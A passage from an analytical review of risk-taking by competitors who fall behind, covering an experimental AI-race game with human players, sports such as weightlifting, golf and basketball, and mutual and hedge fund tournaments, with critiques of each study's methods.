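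Participants responded far less to the caps than the theory suggests. Fernández Domingos and Han compared four simple strategies and worked out which ones a player would have no reason to abandon. Players using those strategies would always choose Unsafe under the 10% and 60% caps and always choose Safe under the 90% cap.

### What position predicted

The finding about falling behind comes from an exploratory analysis of how Unsafe choices varied with a player's lead and both players' previous moves. A negative coefficient for the lead means that players who were further ahead chose Unsafe less often. The coefficient was −0.238 (p = 0.113) in one full model and −0.296 (p = 0.048) in the other, which also controlled for each player's first-round choice. At the conventional threshold of p < 0.05, the result is statistically significant only in the model with that control. At the larger estimate,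 being one step behind would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%.

Both figures apply only when the two players had just chosen Safe. The models also contain a positive interaction between a player's lead and that player's own last move (0.448 and 0.466), which means that the link between position and risk changes after an Unsafe move. Adding up the coefficients gives the effect of each extra step of lead in all four situations:

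| Player's last move | Rival's last move | Without first-round choice | With first-round choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | −0.238 | −0.296 |
| Safe | Unsafe | −0.037 | −0.078 |
| Unsafe | Safe | +0.210 | +0.170 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | +0.249 | +0.205 |

After players had chosen Unsafe themselves, those who were behind were less likely to choose it again than those who were ahead. In the models without interactions, the coefficients on being behind are slightly positive (0.106 and 0.065) but not significant at the 5% level, so players who were behind didn't clearly choose Unsafe more often overall.

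The rules of the game make a player's position hard to interpret. Each Unsafe move gained an extra half step, so the gap between two players was always half a step for every additional Unsafe move the leader had made. A player could fall behind only by choosing Unsafe less often than the rival, and people who habitually chose Unsafe tended to be ahead. Controlling for the first-round choice removes some of this difference in temperament but probably not all. Giving randomly chosen players a head start would solve the problem.

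The rival's last move was a better predictor. Its coefficient was 0.640 (p = 0.001) in one full model and 0.607 (p = 0.002) in the other, enough to raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. Eriksen and Kvaloy's participants had similarly followed the previous winner. The coefficient for the rival's last move falls to 0.282 (p = 0.057) in another model, which allows some pairs to be more prone to Unsafe play than others. In that model, the coefficient for position is −0.286 (p = 0.064).

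The title *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* is therefore too strong. The evidence supports only the narrower, more tentative claim that players who had just chosen Safe were more likely to switch to Unsafe if they were behind. A title about matching a rival's unsafe choices would fit better, but "drives" would still be the wrong word because Fernández Domingos and Han warn against interpreting their estimates as causal.

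Unsafe gave a guaranteed half step, so it was not a long shot either. Under the 90% cap, a player could even earn more by losing. Against a rival who always chose Unsafe, a player who also always chose Unsafe earned 6.8 units on average. A player who chose Safe once and Unsafe from then on earned 16.6, because finishing half a step behind avoided the risk altogether. Some players who chose Unsafe while behind may therefore not have been trying to catch up.

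When a player chose Unsafe, the rival lost 0.4 units that round, and perhaps the race, but the setback affected only the player who had taken the risk.

### Losses, targets and survival

People who are behind might take more risk without working out how it affects their chances of winning. In prospect theory (Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, 1979), people judge results as gains or losses from a reference point and tend to gamble to avoid a loss. In one of Kahneman and Tversky's problems, 92% of respondents preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble loses 3,200 on average. When the same sums were gains, 80% took the certain 3,000. A trailing player who uses the leader's score as the reference point sees being behind as a loss and may gamble to avoid it.

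James March and Zur Shapira, who studied how managers make decisions, argued that risk-taking depends largely on whether people focus on a target they hope to reach or on the point at which they would be ruined. In their account, someone who is below the target and focused on it takes more risk as the shortfall grows, while someone focused on survival becomes more cautious as ruin gets closer. Two competitors who are equally far behind may therefore behave in opposite ways, and one competitor may switch from bold to cautious even if the prize stays the same.

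Researchers can separate these explanations from strategic calculation by changing the prize and keeping the positions the same. If players earn money for their own points and rank doesn't matter, someone 10 points behind has no strategic reason to gamble. If trailing players gamble anyway, they are probably reacting to the deficit itself. Klein and Schmutzler's two-prize contest comes close to this test, and its laggards did react to a defeat that no longer mattered. But they could respond only with effort, so the result doesn't show that they would have taken more risk.

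Another test would offer a trailing player a bet too small to change who wins. In a winner-take-all contest, a bet that can add at most 20 points is of no use to a player who is 30 points behind. A player who hates to accept a loss might still take it to narrow the gap.

A leader who calculates would consider the correlation between bets, but neither psychological theory gives the leader a reason to. Nieken and Sliwka's participants mostly followed a theory in which this correlation is crucial, which favours calculation. In Kräkel and colleagues' experiment, underdogs gambled most when their handicap was most obvious and least when gambling was worth most. That fits a reaction to being behind, but it also fits players who calculate only one move ahead.

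An experimenter could test March and Shapira's account against the other two by keeping the deficit the same and varying how close a player is to elimination. Suppose two players are each 10 points behind with one bet left, and losing 5 more points would eliminate only one of them. If elimination pays the same as any other defeat, a player who calculates the odds has the same reason to gamble in either position, and prospect theory gives neither player a reason to hold back. Of the three accounts, only March and Shapira's, in which attention shifts towards survival, would predict more caution from the player close to elimination.

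## Sports and games

In professional sport, unlike in laboratory experiments, careers and large prizes depend on the result. Competitors can see where they stand, and there are records of almost everything they do. *Leading-effect vs. Risk-taking in Dynamic Tournaments* (Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach, 2013) points out that athletes' goals are also fairly simple and the outcomes clear. The main difficulty is measuring risk. Many sports record only results, and these may vary widely because competitors gamble deliberately or just because they play erratically.

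### The weight on the bar

Weightlifters must announce each weight before attempting it. In international competitions, each athlete has three attempts at the snatch, which takes the bar overhead in one movement, and then three at the clean and jerk, which takes two. The final score is the sum of the athlete's best successful lift of each type. Within each type, an athlete can't reduce the weight after a failure and must add at least a kilogram after a success. A heavier bar brings a bigger gain if the lift succeeds but makes failure more likely, so Genakos and Pagliero measured risk by the announced weight.

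Genakos and Pagliero collected data on 41,550 weightlifting attempts by 3,763 athletes at the Olympics and the World and European Championships from 1990 to 2006. (An athlete who changed weight class counts as a new one.) An athlete's best and worst interim ranks in a competition differed by 6.4 places on average. This let them compare the same person in different positions at the same event, controlling for the weight of the previous lift and whether it succeeded.

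| Interim rank | Extra weight announced, compared with being first |
|---|---|
| 2nd | 0.40 kg |
| 3rd | 0.50 kg |
| 4th | 0.74 kg |
| 6th | 0.89 kg |
| 8th | 0.81 kg |
| 10th | 0.77 kg |
| 13th | 0.56 kg |

Risk rose from first place to sixth and then fell. After 17th place, it didn't differ significantly from the leader's. The figures in the table probably understate the rise, because earlier attempts affect both an athlete's rank and the next choice of weight. When Genakos and Pagliero corrected for this, the difference between first and sixth place grew to at least 1.8 kg. They describe that as half the average increase between attempts, but it is nearer 60% based on their own averages. In the corrected estimates, the difference from first place also disappears sooner, between 11th and 15th. Every method produces an inverted U, though the size of the effect varies.

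This shape fits the idea that people gamble when they still have hope of catching up. A lifter in sixth place may be one or two good lifts from a medal. From tenth place, a successful lift moved an athlete up only 1.6 places on average, so a heavier bar offered little chance of a prize. The largest differences between neighbouring ranks were between first and second place and between third and fourth, where fourth place earns no medal. Athletes and their coaches therefore seem to have responded to what they could win as well as to how many people were ahead.

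Athletes also announced about 1.2 kg more than usual when the rival just ahead was close and the one just behind was far away, and about 1.2 kg less in the opposite situation.

Genakos and Pagliero didn't test whether the heavier attempts led to better final places. Each extra kilogram cut the chance of success by about 1.2 percentage points, and whether the extra weight is worth that risk depends on what the athlete has already lifted. Suppose a lifter has a 50% chance of snatching 123 kg and a 47.6% chance of snatching 125 kg. If the lifter has already managed 120 kg, attempting 125 kg instead of 123 kg raises the expected improvement from 1.5 kg to 2.4 kg. If the lifter has no successful snatch yet, it lowers the expected result from 61.5 kg to 59.5 kg.

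Athletes also failed more often when ranked near the top. At a given weight, an athlete in sixth place was at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than the same athlete in first. Genakos and Pagliero think psychological pressure is the most likely reason, since tiredness, how close the competition was and the number of places at stake didn't account for the difference. Success rates were also about 13 percentage points lower at the Olympics and World Championships than at the less prestigious European Championships.

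These failures complicate the finding about risk, because a leader who expects to struggle under pressure has a good reason to choose a lighter bar. Part of the gap between leaders and chasers may therefore come from the leaders' nerves. Athletes further down the rankings announced less weight than those in sixth place but lifted it more reliably. Their high success rate makes it unlikely that the discouragement effect had led them to stop trying.

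### Whether the gambles paid

In football, a coach who is losing can replace a defender with a forward, which makes a goal at either end more likely. Grund and Gürtler (2005), in *An Empirical Study on Risk Taking in Tournaments*, examined all 306 matches of the 2003/04 season in Germany's top division. A win earned three points, a draw one and a defeat none, so a team that was a goal down could gain points by scoring but could not lose any by conceding again. About 24% of the 1,682 substitutions made a team more attacking. For a team one goal worse off, that average would rise to about 32%.

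Grund and Gürtler concluded that these gambles failed. Teams that made more attacking changes tended to do worse between their first substitution and the final whistle. The association was clear for goals but significant only at the 10% level for league points.

Their method may exaggerate the harm, however, because they added up the risk in all of a team's substitutions, including those made after further goals. If a team concedes again after its first substitution, its coach may respond by sending on another forward. The attacking substitution would then seem to have made the result worse, although the goal came first. Similarly, if a team scores and then brings on a defender, the defensive substitution would seem to have improved the result. The study is good evidence that losing coaches take more risk, but much weaker evidence that doing so worsens their results.

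Basketball researchers have reached different conclusions about late three-point shots. *Risk Taking Behavior in Tournaments* (Grund, Höcker and Zimmermann, 2010) found that trailing teams attempted more three-pointers in the 2007/08 NBA season. This was inefficient in the vast majority of cases, and improved a team's chance of winning only when it was far behind. That fits Skinner's calculation that a small deficit doesn't justify a gamble that lowers the expected score.

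In *Live by the Three, Die by the Three?*, Goldman and Rao used four years of play-by-play data and judged trailing teams more favourably. A trailing team that is running out of time should attempt some three-pointers it would normally turn down. Its success rate on three-pointers should therefore fall relative to its rate on two-pointers, and this drop isn't a sign of bad judgement. They found strong evidence of this pattern among trailing teams.

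The two findings may be compatible. Goldman and Rao tested whether the mix of shots moves in the right direction as a team's need for risk grows. A team could pass that test and still start gambling too early or at too small a deficit, the mistake Grund and colleagues describe. Trailing teams also became more accurate with both types of shot. Goldman and Rao attribute this to motivation, so extra effort may contribute as much to a comeback as extra risk does.

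Golf provides the best evidence of successful gambles. In most professional tournaments, only about the top 70 players continue after the first 36 holes, and the rest earn nothing. *Performance and Risk Taking under Threat of Elimination* (Adams and Waddell, 2017) studied 2,630 players in 526 tournaments from 2002 to 2016. Adams and Waddell compared the choices each player made when just inside this cut line and when just outside it in the same tournament. On some holes, a player can try to reach the green in fewer shots than usual, at the risk of landing in a hazard. Organisers record each attempt and whether it succeeds, so Adams and Waddell could separate the decision to gamble from the result.

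Players outside the cut line took the risk 2.7 percentage points more often. They had only about seven such chances before the cut, so this amounts to roughly one extra gamble every five tournaments. Their risky shots also reached the green about one percentage point more often. Players played about 1.8 strokes better over 36 holes when they faced elimination, and more than half of that improvement came from putting, which offers little opportunity for risk.

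The estimate of 1.8 strokes may be too high, because a bad hole can push a player outside the cut line and also makes that player's other holes look good by comparison. In Genakos and Pagliero's simpler estimates, the same problem roughly doubled the apparent advantage of being ranked lower. This problem should affect scores more than decisions to take risks.

As the cut approached, players outside the line kept taking extra risks at about the same rate but succeeded less often. On the last two holes before the cut, they scored worse than when they were inside it. McFall and Rotthoff (2020), in *Risk-taking dynamics in tournaments*, also found that players on either side of the cut line made different choices on the second shots of par-five holes, where a player must often choose between a risky shot and a cautious one.

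A setback can make golfers bolder even when it hardly changes their position. In research by McFall that Wake Forest University described, players penalised for hitting their first shot into water or out of bounds were much more likely to play aggressively afterwards, and their performance suffered. McFall attributes the aggressive play to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. The players might have been trying to get back to the score they expected on that hole, which would fit prospect theory better than a calculation about prizes. But a penalty also changes where and how the next shot is played, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the player's feelings.

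Match-play golf favours risk because players compete hole by hole, so a disastrous score on one hole loses only that hole. Ozbeklik and Smith (2017), in *Risk taking in competition*, analysed 579 matches. According to Adams and Waddell's summary, lower-ranked players and those playing worse than their opponent took more risk. The study measured risk by how much a player's scores varied, so erratic play could be mistaken for deliberate risk-taking. This measure therefore can't show clearly whether deliberate risks helped.

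### Trailing without gambling

Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach came closest to a randomised experiment. In the later rounds of European club football, two teams play each other twice, and a random draw decides which plays at home first. Home teams won 53% of first games and lost only 21%, so chance gave some teams a much better start. Reaching the next round was often worth more than €3 million.

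If teams that were behind after the first game gambled in the second, the second games should have had fewer draws and more goals. Across 573 pairs of games, the mix of wins, draws and defeats was almost the same in both. Average goals per game rose from 2.48 to 2.70, but the number of goals in the second game was unrelated to the size of the deficit after the first. Teams that played the second game at home went through 51.8% of the time, which is not statistically different from half. Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach therefore describe the effect of risk-taking as negligible. Because they found no clear gamble, they could not judge whether gambling worked.

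They draw on Nieken and Sliwka's theory about correlated bets to argue that the team that plays at home first expects its opponent to gamble later and takes more risk itself from the start. But they infer this from the similarity of the two games and have no direct record of tactics. Total goals could also hide a change in risk, because the total may hardly move if the losing team attacks while the leading team defends. And a team that starts the second game a goal down still has 90 minutes to score by playing normally, whereas the coaches Grund and Gürtler studied made decisions during the match, with less time left.

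Two studies suggest that teams may respond less clearly than individuals (Mueller-Langer and Andreoli-Versbach; Adams and Waddell). Players in a team can have different incentives, and the team's result may conceal what each of them does. That can't be the whole explanation, since losing football coaches and trailing basketball teams did change their tactics.

Risk-taking also depends on who is playing and what a defeat would mean. *Gender Differences in Risk-Taking* (Böheim, Freudenthaler and Lackner, 2016) compares the NBA with the WNBA, its women's counterpart. Near the end of a game, when a successful risk could secure a win, men's teams took more risk and women's teams took less. The difference grew as time ran out. But men's teams did not take more risk when failure could mean losing the whole tournament.

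A team that is certain to be eliminated unless it scores gains nothing from caution. If some of these teams were in that position, their behaviour fits March and Shapira's account, in which attention shifts from winning to survival, better than a calculation of the odds. Golfers facing elimination generally took more risk, but the highest-ranked didn't. Adams and Waddell suggest that experienced players are more comfortable with their usual style. Top players are also more likely to make the cut without taking unusual risks.

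### Leaders under pressure

In *The Liability of Leading*, Boyle and Shapira found that leaders in the *Jeopardy!* Tournament of Champions tended to take excessive risks to stay in front. Contestants on *Jeopardy!*, an American quiz show, can bet part of their score on a question. Leaders concentrated on the position they hoped to keep, while followers' attention shifted between winning and surviving. The finding conflicts with the popular belief about trailing competitors, which assumes that leaders are cautious.

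A leader on *Jeopardy!* sometimes has to bet, but betting more than necessary can make the leader less likely to win. Suppose the leader has $20,000 before the final question and the only serious rival has $12,000. The rival could double that to $24,000, so the leader needs to bet $4,001 to be sure of winning with a correct answer. A bet of $10,000 gives no better protection, and a wrong answer would leave the leader with $10,000, so the rival could win without betting anything. With the smaller bet, a wrong answer would leave the leader with $15,999, which is more than the rival's $12,000.

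Goldman and Rao found that as a basketball team's lead shrank, the team became more cautious and attempted fewer three-pointers. It should have become less cautious, because protecting the lead was no longer enough. Goldman and Rao conclude that teams misjudge risk when winning but not when losing. If leaders misjudge risk more than trailing competitors do, a difference in risk-taking between them doesn't show that the trailing side has changed its behaviour, because the leader may have changed instead.

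Rewards also affect how much risk people take when they aren't behind. Grund and Gürtler cite research by Lee on the World Poker Tour, in which professionals played more riskily when they could win a lot of money and lose little.

### Crashes

Motor racing differs from these sports because an aggressive move can injure the driver and other people. In NASCAR, the main American stock-car racing organisation, researchers have used accidents as a sign of risk-taking. *Competitive crowding and risk taking in a tournament* (Bothner, Kang and Stuart, 2007) focused on "crowding from below", the number of competitors capable of overtaking a driver. Adams and Waddell summarise the finding as more accidents when closely ranked drivers are nearby. The study therefore links accidents to being closely pressed, which isn't the same as being behind, since a driver in second place can have five close pursuers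 and a driver far down the field may have none.

Wood, O'Roark and Demblowski (2012), in *Tournament Chasing NASCAR Style*, studied the Chase for the Cup, a playoff in which the top drivers compete for the championship while lower-ranked drivers race alongside them. Playoff races had more accidents. Before the playoff, a driver's rank relative to the leader predicted accidents better than the gap in points did, which suggests that drivers care more about their rank than about how many points they are behind.

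Accidents are a rough measure of how much risk a driver chose to take, though. A careful driver can be caught in a crash that someone else caused, and a successful gamble doesn't appear in the accident count. The NASCAR evidence is better at showing that competitive pressure can reduce safety than at showing which drivers are responsible.

### Rules, clocks and bystanders

The studies cover gambles that the rules allow, such as a losing football coach sending on another forward, and competitors can make most of them without dropping any precaution. They don't show that a coach who attacks more when losing would also break a safety rule if nobody enforced it. A company that falls behind often has more freedom than a coach, because it may decide for itself how much testing to do and what counts as passing.

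Athletes also know when the contest will end. A basketball team can see that ordinary play won't close a ten-point gap in the last minute, and a lifter knows which attempt is the last. A laboratory in a research race usually can't tell whether its rival will finish next month or in five years, so it may gamble while it still has plenty of time to catch up, or continue with ordinary work until it is too late. A losing athlete can also usually compete again, while a failed company may not get a second chance.

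Most of the losses in these studies fell on the competitor who took the risk. A failed lift lowers the lifter's score, and a missed three-pointer hurts the shooter's own team. Motor racing is the exception. Accidents there are most clearly linked to pressure from close rivals, which a leader can face too.

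## Mutual funds and hedge funds

A mutual fund pools many investors' money, and a manager decides what to buy with it. At the end of each year the press ranks the funds by their returns, and investors put new money into the top funds. Chen, Hughson and Stoughton (2024), in *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, found that the best-performing 5% of US share funds grew by nearly 12% over the following year, not counting investment returns. Investors also withdraw money from poor performers, but they are slower to leave a bad fund than to join a good one.

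Managers usually earn a percentage of the assets they manage, so this pattern gives them a convex payoff. If a company charges 1% a year on a $1 billion fund, 12% growth adds $1.2 million to its yearly income, while falling from a poor rank to a worse one may cost it little. *Tournaments in the UK Mutual Fund Industry* (Jans and Otten, 2005) compares the manager's position to holding a free call option, which pays off if a price rises and costs nothing if it falls.

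Researchers have argued for thirty years about whether fund managers who are behind take more risk, even though funds should be a good place to study the question. Thousands of funds compete every year, and a manager can change a portfolio's risk quickly, for example by holding less cash or buying more volatile shares.

### Losers and winners at mid-year

Brown, Harlow and Starks (1996), in *Of Tournaments and Temptations*, started the argument. They reasoned that a manager who was behind at mid-year would gamble in the months that remained, while one who was ahead would protect the lead. They had data on 334 growth-oriented US funds from 1976 to 1991, and their tests covered the twelve calendar years from 1980. The method had four steps:

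1. Calculate each fund's total return from January to a cut-off month, such as July.
2. Call the funds above the median winners and those below it losers.
3. Divide the standard deviation of each fund's monthly returns after the cut-off by the standard deviation before it.
4. Count the winners and losers whose ratios are above and below the median ratio.

If rank made no difference, each of the four groups in the last step would hold about a quarter of the funds. Brown and colleagues found that losers tended to increase their volatility more than winners did. The comparison is relative, so a loser whose volatility fell could still count toward this result if winners' volatility fell further.

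The effect was much stronger in the last few years of the period, according to a strategy+business account of the study, and Jans and Otten note that it was absent before 1986. Brown and colleagues linked its growth to the industry's expansion and to investors' increasing awareness of fund performance.

With a July cut-off, each ratio uses seven monthly returns before and five after. Even if a manager never changed the fund's risk, chance would put the ratio below 0.6 or above 1.6 about a third of the time. A large sample can average out this noise, but it can't remove an error that pushes losers' ratios up and winners' ratios down. Later critics proposed several such errors.

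### Daily returns

Busse (2001), in *Another Look at Mutual Fund Tournaments*, repeated the test with daily returns, which measure volatility far more precisely than monthly returns. Losers again seemed to raise their risk more than winners in the monthly data, but the effect disappeared in the daily data.

Busse traced the difference to autocorrelation, the tendency of one day's return to resemble the next. If gains tend to follow gains and losses follow losses, daily movements add up to larger monthly ones. A correlation of 0.1 between neighbouring days makes the monthly standard deviation about 9% higher than if the days were unrelated. A fund whose autocorrelation rises in the second half of the year will therefore look riskier in monthly data, even if its daily swings stay the same size.

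Daily data didn't settle the matter. Jans and Otten cite work by Goriaev, Nijman and Werker, who concluded that autocorrelation distorts tests that use daily returns more than tests that use monthly ones. In a 2011 version of *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments*, Chen and colleagues agreed with Busse that monthly data are biased, but thought the bias had, if anything, made the 1996 result look weaker than it was.

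### How ranking funds can create a false effect

Schwarz (2012), in *Mutual Fund Tournaments*, identified a different problem, called sorting bias. Ranking funds by their returns also tends to sort them by risk, because risky funds gain more in a rising market and lose more in a falling one. Unusually high or low risk then tends to return towards normal (mean reversion).

Suppose 100 fund managers ignore their rank. In each half-year, 50 funds chosen at random have a volatility of 20% and the other 50 have a volatility of 10%. The market rises in the first half, so 40 of the 50 risky funds finish above the median, along with 10 of the cautious ones. The winners' average volatility is then 18% and the losers' is 12%. In the second half, the risky funds are again chosen at random, so both groups average 15%. If the market had fallen in the first half, only 10 of the risky funds would have finished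 above the median.

| Average volatility, first half → second half | After a rising market | After a falling market |
|---|---|---|
| Winners | 18% → 15% | 12% → 15% |
| Losers | 12% → 15% | 18% → 15% |

No one in the example has reacted to anything, but after a rising market the losers seem to take more risk and the winners seem to protect their lead. After a falling market, they seem to do the opposite.

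Comparing funds that started with the same risk removes the false effect. Among the 50 funds with 20% volatility in the first half, average volatility falls to 15% for both winners and losers. *A note on sorting bias correction in regression-based mutual fund tournament tests* (Karoui and Meier, 2015) shows that controlling for first-half volatility in a regression removes most of the bias.

Schwarz, who identified the sorting bias, devised a more complicated correction for it and still found that managers who were behind at mid-year increased their risk, regardless of how the market had performed in the first half. Sorting bias is a good reason to distrust the early tests, but the corrected results support Brown and colleagues.

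### Risk that nobody chose

A fund can also become riskier without its manager making any trades. Share prices tend to swing more after they fall, so a fund that holds many losing shares becomes more volatile.

Karoui and Meier (2015), in *Fund performance and subsequent risk*, used the holdings of 5,565 US funds between 1991 and 2010 to separate passive changes in risk from active ones. They calculated how volatile each fund would have been if the manager had kept the same shares, and subtracted that from the fund's actual volatility. They call the difference the volatility gap and use it to measure how the manager's trading changed the fund's risk.

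Passive changes accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in how funds' volatility changed. A fund's mid-year rank had no significant relationship with changes in the volatility gap, over the whole period or in either decade. Index funds, which copy a market index and give their managers almost no room to gamble, showed a pattern similar to that of actively managed funds. Individual shares, which have no manager, showed a stronger pattern.

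Karoui and Meier conclude that the evidence for tournament behaviour is weak. They found some sign of it in managers' trading before the end of June, but the effect was small. They also acknowledge that some managers may have seen their risk rise and chosen not to reduce it. That choice would not show up in the volatility gap, because a manager who is behind and welcomes the extra volatility does not need to trade.

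In Karoui and Meier's ordinary test, which ignores holdings, winners raised their risk more than losers from 1991 to 2000, but losers raised it more from 2001 to 2010. Jans and Otten found the opposite reversal among 422 British funds, where losers raised their risk more from 1989 to 1996 and winners did from 1997 to 2003. They suggest that managers read the 1996 study, expected losers to gamble and adjusted their own strategies.

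That explanation doesn't fit the American figures well, because losers there gambled more after the study came out. Jans and Otten also used the four-group method without controlling for first-half risk. Their later period includes the long fall in share prices after 2000, when sorting bias would make winners appear to gamble more than losers.

### Theories in which the winner gambles

Some theorists argue that funds that are ahead in a tournament should take more risk than those behind. In a model by Taylor (2003), two funds each choose between a risky investment and a safe one. Both choose unpredictably, as in the earlier matching-pennies example, but the leading fund is more likely to choose the risky investment.

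*Difference in Interim Performance and Risk Taking with Short-Sale Constraints* (Basak and Makarov, 2010) reaches a similar result in a model with many funds. Each manager can hold a risky stock or a safe bond. The inflow of new money rises ever more steeply the further a fund beats the industry average, so managers want their results to differ from the average as much as possible.

Suppose the average fund is worth 100 at mid-year and half the industry's money is in the stock. If the stock then moves by 10%, the average fund moves by 5.

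| Fund's value at mid-year | Difference from the average fund's movement if it holds the stock | The same if it holds the bond |
|---|---|---|
| 120 (a winner) | 7 | 5 |
| 80 (a loser) | 3 | 5 |

The winner stands out more by holding the stock, because it has more money to put at risk, while the loser stands out more by holding the bond. The bond makes the loser's value perfectly steady, but the loser is still gambling on its rank, since it will overtake other funds if the stock falls. A researcher who measured only the volatility of the loser's returns would call the fund cautious.

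Researchers such as Busse saw no tournament because losers didn't raise their risk, but Basak and Makarov argue that there may have been one anyway. That is possible, but it makes the idea of a fund tournament hard to disprove, because the data fit the 1996 theory if losers gamble and Taylor's theory if winners do. The case for treating the evidence cautiously is stronger than the case that it supports either theory.

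### When the leader does the adjusting

Chen and colleagues offer a third account, in which every fund starts the year with as much risk as it can take and only the leader adjusts later. A leader with more than one rival should reduce its risk only when its lead is large.

Suppose a leader has two rivals who are tied with each other. Each rival's remaining return has a standard deviation of 10 points. With a 2-point lead, the leader wins 34% of the time by taking no risk and 39% by taking as much risk as the rivals. With a 10-point lead, the leader wins 71% of the time by taking no risk and 63% by taking as much risk as the rivals.

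To test this, Chen and colleagues used daily returns for US share funds from 1999 to 2022, with 58,419 yearly observations, and compared each fund with others of the same style. Funds in the top fifth at the end of June reduced their annual volatility by 0.42 percentage points more than funds in the middle. The reduction came mainly from the best performers, with funds in the top 5% reducing theirs by about 2 points and those between the 80th and 90th percentiles hardly changing. Leaders also cut volatility more when less of the year remained, as the theory predicts.

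However, funds in the bottom fifth also cut their volatility, by 0.34 points more than the middle group. The model can't explain this, because it predicts that a fund that is behind will keep gambling. In the 2011 version, which covered 1999 to 2007, trailing funds merely failed to add risk. The abstract of the version published in 2025 calls the evidence "strong and robust support", which is fair for the leaders but not for the trailing funds.

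Mean reversion may explain part of both cuts in risk. A fund that is far ahead or far behind in June has probably taken more risk than usual, so its volatility would tend to fall anyway. Chen and colleagues reply that the cuts grow faster with the size of a fund's lead than with the size of its deficit, which suggests that leaders reduce risk deliberately. But their basic regression doesn't control for first-half volatility, so it remains uncertain how much of the leaders' cut is deliberate.

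The model also assumes that adding risk does not lower a fund's average performance. But Karoui and Meier, and Lee, Patel and Venkatesan (2026) in *The Risk of Outsourcing*, both cite work by Huang and colleagues, which found that funds that increase their risk tend to perform worse. In the 2011 version, Chen and colleagues pointed out that if a gamble lowered average performance, their prediction would change, and managers would avoid the gamble early in the year and turn to it only near the end.

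### Fear of dismissal

Fund managers can lose their jobs after a bad year, which may be why some trailing managers become cautious. Kempf, Ruenzi and Thiele (2009), in *Employment risk, compensation incentives, and managerial risk taking*, found that managers with a poor first half tended to cut their risk relative to the leaders when the fear of dismissal outweighed the prospect of higher pay. These managers tended to raise it when their jobs were safer. The balance between the two incentives shifts with the state of the economy, which may explain some of the reversals between periods.

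*Fund Flows, Performance, Managerial Career Concerns, and Risk Taking* describes a U-shaped pattern instead, in which managers far ahead of or far behind their peers are more likely to increase their risk than those in between. Those far ahead are unlikely to lose their jobs. Those far behind may expect to be fired unless their results improve, so caution no longer protects them. Fear of being fired could therefore lead managers with mediocre records to take less risk and those with terrible records to take more.

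Lee and colleagues studied managers for whom dismissal is an especially serious threat. More than 30% of US stock funds now hire an outside firm to choose their investments. Over half of these firms run only one such fund, and the fund's owner can usually end the contract without asking shareholders. After poor performance, an outsourced fund is 60% more likely to close than one its owner manages in-house.

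Lee and colleagues used data from 1999 to 2024 to measure how far each fund was from its benchmark, the market index it tries to beat, at the end of June. Funds close to the benchmark increased their risk the most, and this relationship was about twice as strong among outsourced funds. It was still stronger among outsourced funds after they accounted for the possibility that owners outsource funds that would have been riskier anyway. They argue that a firm whose fund is close to the benchmark can still save its contract with a good second half of the year, whereas a firm whose fund is far behind probably can't.

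The theory needs some adjustment because, if a firm keeps its contract only by beating the benchmark, funds slightly behind the benchmark have the most to gain from extra variance, rather than funds level with it. The main regression uses the squared distance from the benchmark, so it treats a fund 2 points ahead the same as a fund 2 points behind.

The effects are also small. Based on the coefficients, an outsourced fund 10 percentage points away from its benchmark would have a ratio of later to earlier risk about 0.016 lower than a fund level with its benchmark. For in-house funds, the difference is about 0.009. Mean reversion could also produce some of the effect, since funds with large swings in the first half are the most likely to end up far from the benchmark.

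Other research also suggests that trailing funds gamble mainly when they have a realistic chance of catching the winners. Swedroe's *Underperformance Can Mean More Risk* summarises a study in which funds within "striking distance" of the winners increased their risk the most, much like the weightlifters just outside the medals. Gambling made a fund more likely to move up the rankings, but it didn't improve final rankings on average, because the occasional failures were severe.

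### Hedge funds

Hedge funds are private funds for institutions and wealthy investors. They can borrow heavily and bet on falling prices. Their managers usually receive a fixed percentage of assets plus a performance fee, which is a share of any profit. Many managers can collect the performance fee only when the fund is above its high-water mark, the highest value it has previously reached. After a loss, these managers must recover the money before they can earn the fee again.

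Brown, Goetzmann and Park (2001) found that hedge funds with strong returns reduced their risk, while poor performers left theirs unchanged. Their data came from a commercial database to which funds report voluntarily. In *The Who and How of Hedge Fund Risk Shifting* (2024), Andrews and Gadgil of the US Treasury's Office of Financial Research used better data, from confidential reports that large hedge funds must file with regulators. Their sample has 10,274 yearly observations from 2013 to 2022, and they controlled for first-half volatility, which should remove most of the sorting bias.

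Funds at the bottom of the mid-year ranking later increased the standard deviation of their monthly returns by 0.2 percentage points more than funds at the top. The average standard deviation was 4%, so the difference was about a twentieth of normal volatility. Funds below their high-water marks also increased their risk more than funds above them.

The best performers also raised their risk relative to funds in the middle, but by less than the worst performers did. Andrews and Gadgil suggest that successful managers feel secure in their jobs and gamble for a larger reward. This U-shaped pattern contradicts the earlier hedge fund study and differs from Chen and colleagues' finding that mutual funds at both ends of the ranking cut their risk.

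The worst-performing hedge funds increased their leverage (the size of their positions relative to investors' money) by 10 percentage points more than their peers did. The best performers moved away from what other hedge funds were doing, even though copying them would have protected their lead.

Pressure from investors seems to have encouraged struggling funds to take more risk. Among the worst performers, funds whose investors could all withdraw within 30 days raised their monthly volatility by 0.2 points more than funds whose investors had to stay. Funds that borrowed increased their risk less after performing poorly, perhaps because their creditors were watching them or forced them to reduce their positions.

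Most of the money at stake in mutual funds and hedge funds belongs to clients. They share the gains if a manager's gamble succeeds, but they didn't choose it and may lose money because the manager was trying to keep a job. These gambles can also affect outsiders. Andrews and Gadgil warn that hedge funds may amplify market turmoil if they add risk after losses. Knowledge at Wharton describes research that found lagging mutual fund managers push up the prices of risky shares beyond what their returns may justify.

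### How strong the fund evidence is

The fund studies are weak evidence that competitors who fall behind take more risk. Schwarz's corrected test and the hedge fund data support this, and I give them more weight than the 1996 result because both deal with sorting bias. But neither shows that managers took more risk because of their rank, and the holdings data suggest that market changes caused much of what looks like gambling in mutual funds.

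The effects are also small, even though fund managers can change their risk in an afternoon. In Chen and colleagues' data, average volatility is 20%, and the change in volatility differs by less than a tenth of a percentage point between the top and bottom fifths of funds. This may be partly because the contest is mild. New money goes to roughly the top fifth of funds rather than a single winner, and a manager in the middle can keep a comfortable income without doing anything unusual.

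The evidence is better for two narrower claims. The first is that mutual funds with very large leads reduce their risk, especially late in the year. The second is that the threat of dismissal can make a trailing manager more cautious if the job still seems possible to save, or more likely to gamble if it doesn't.

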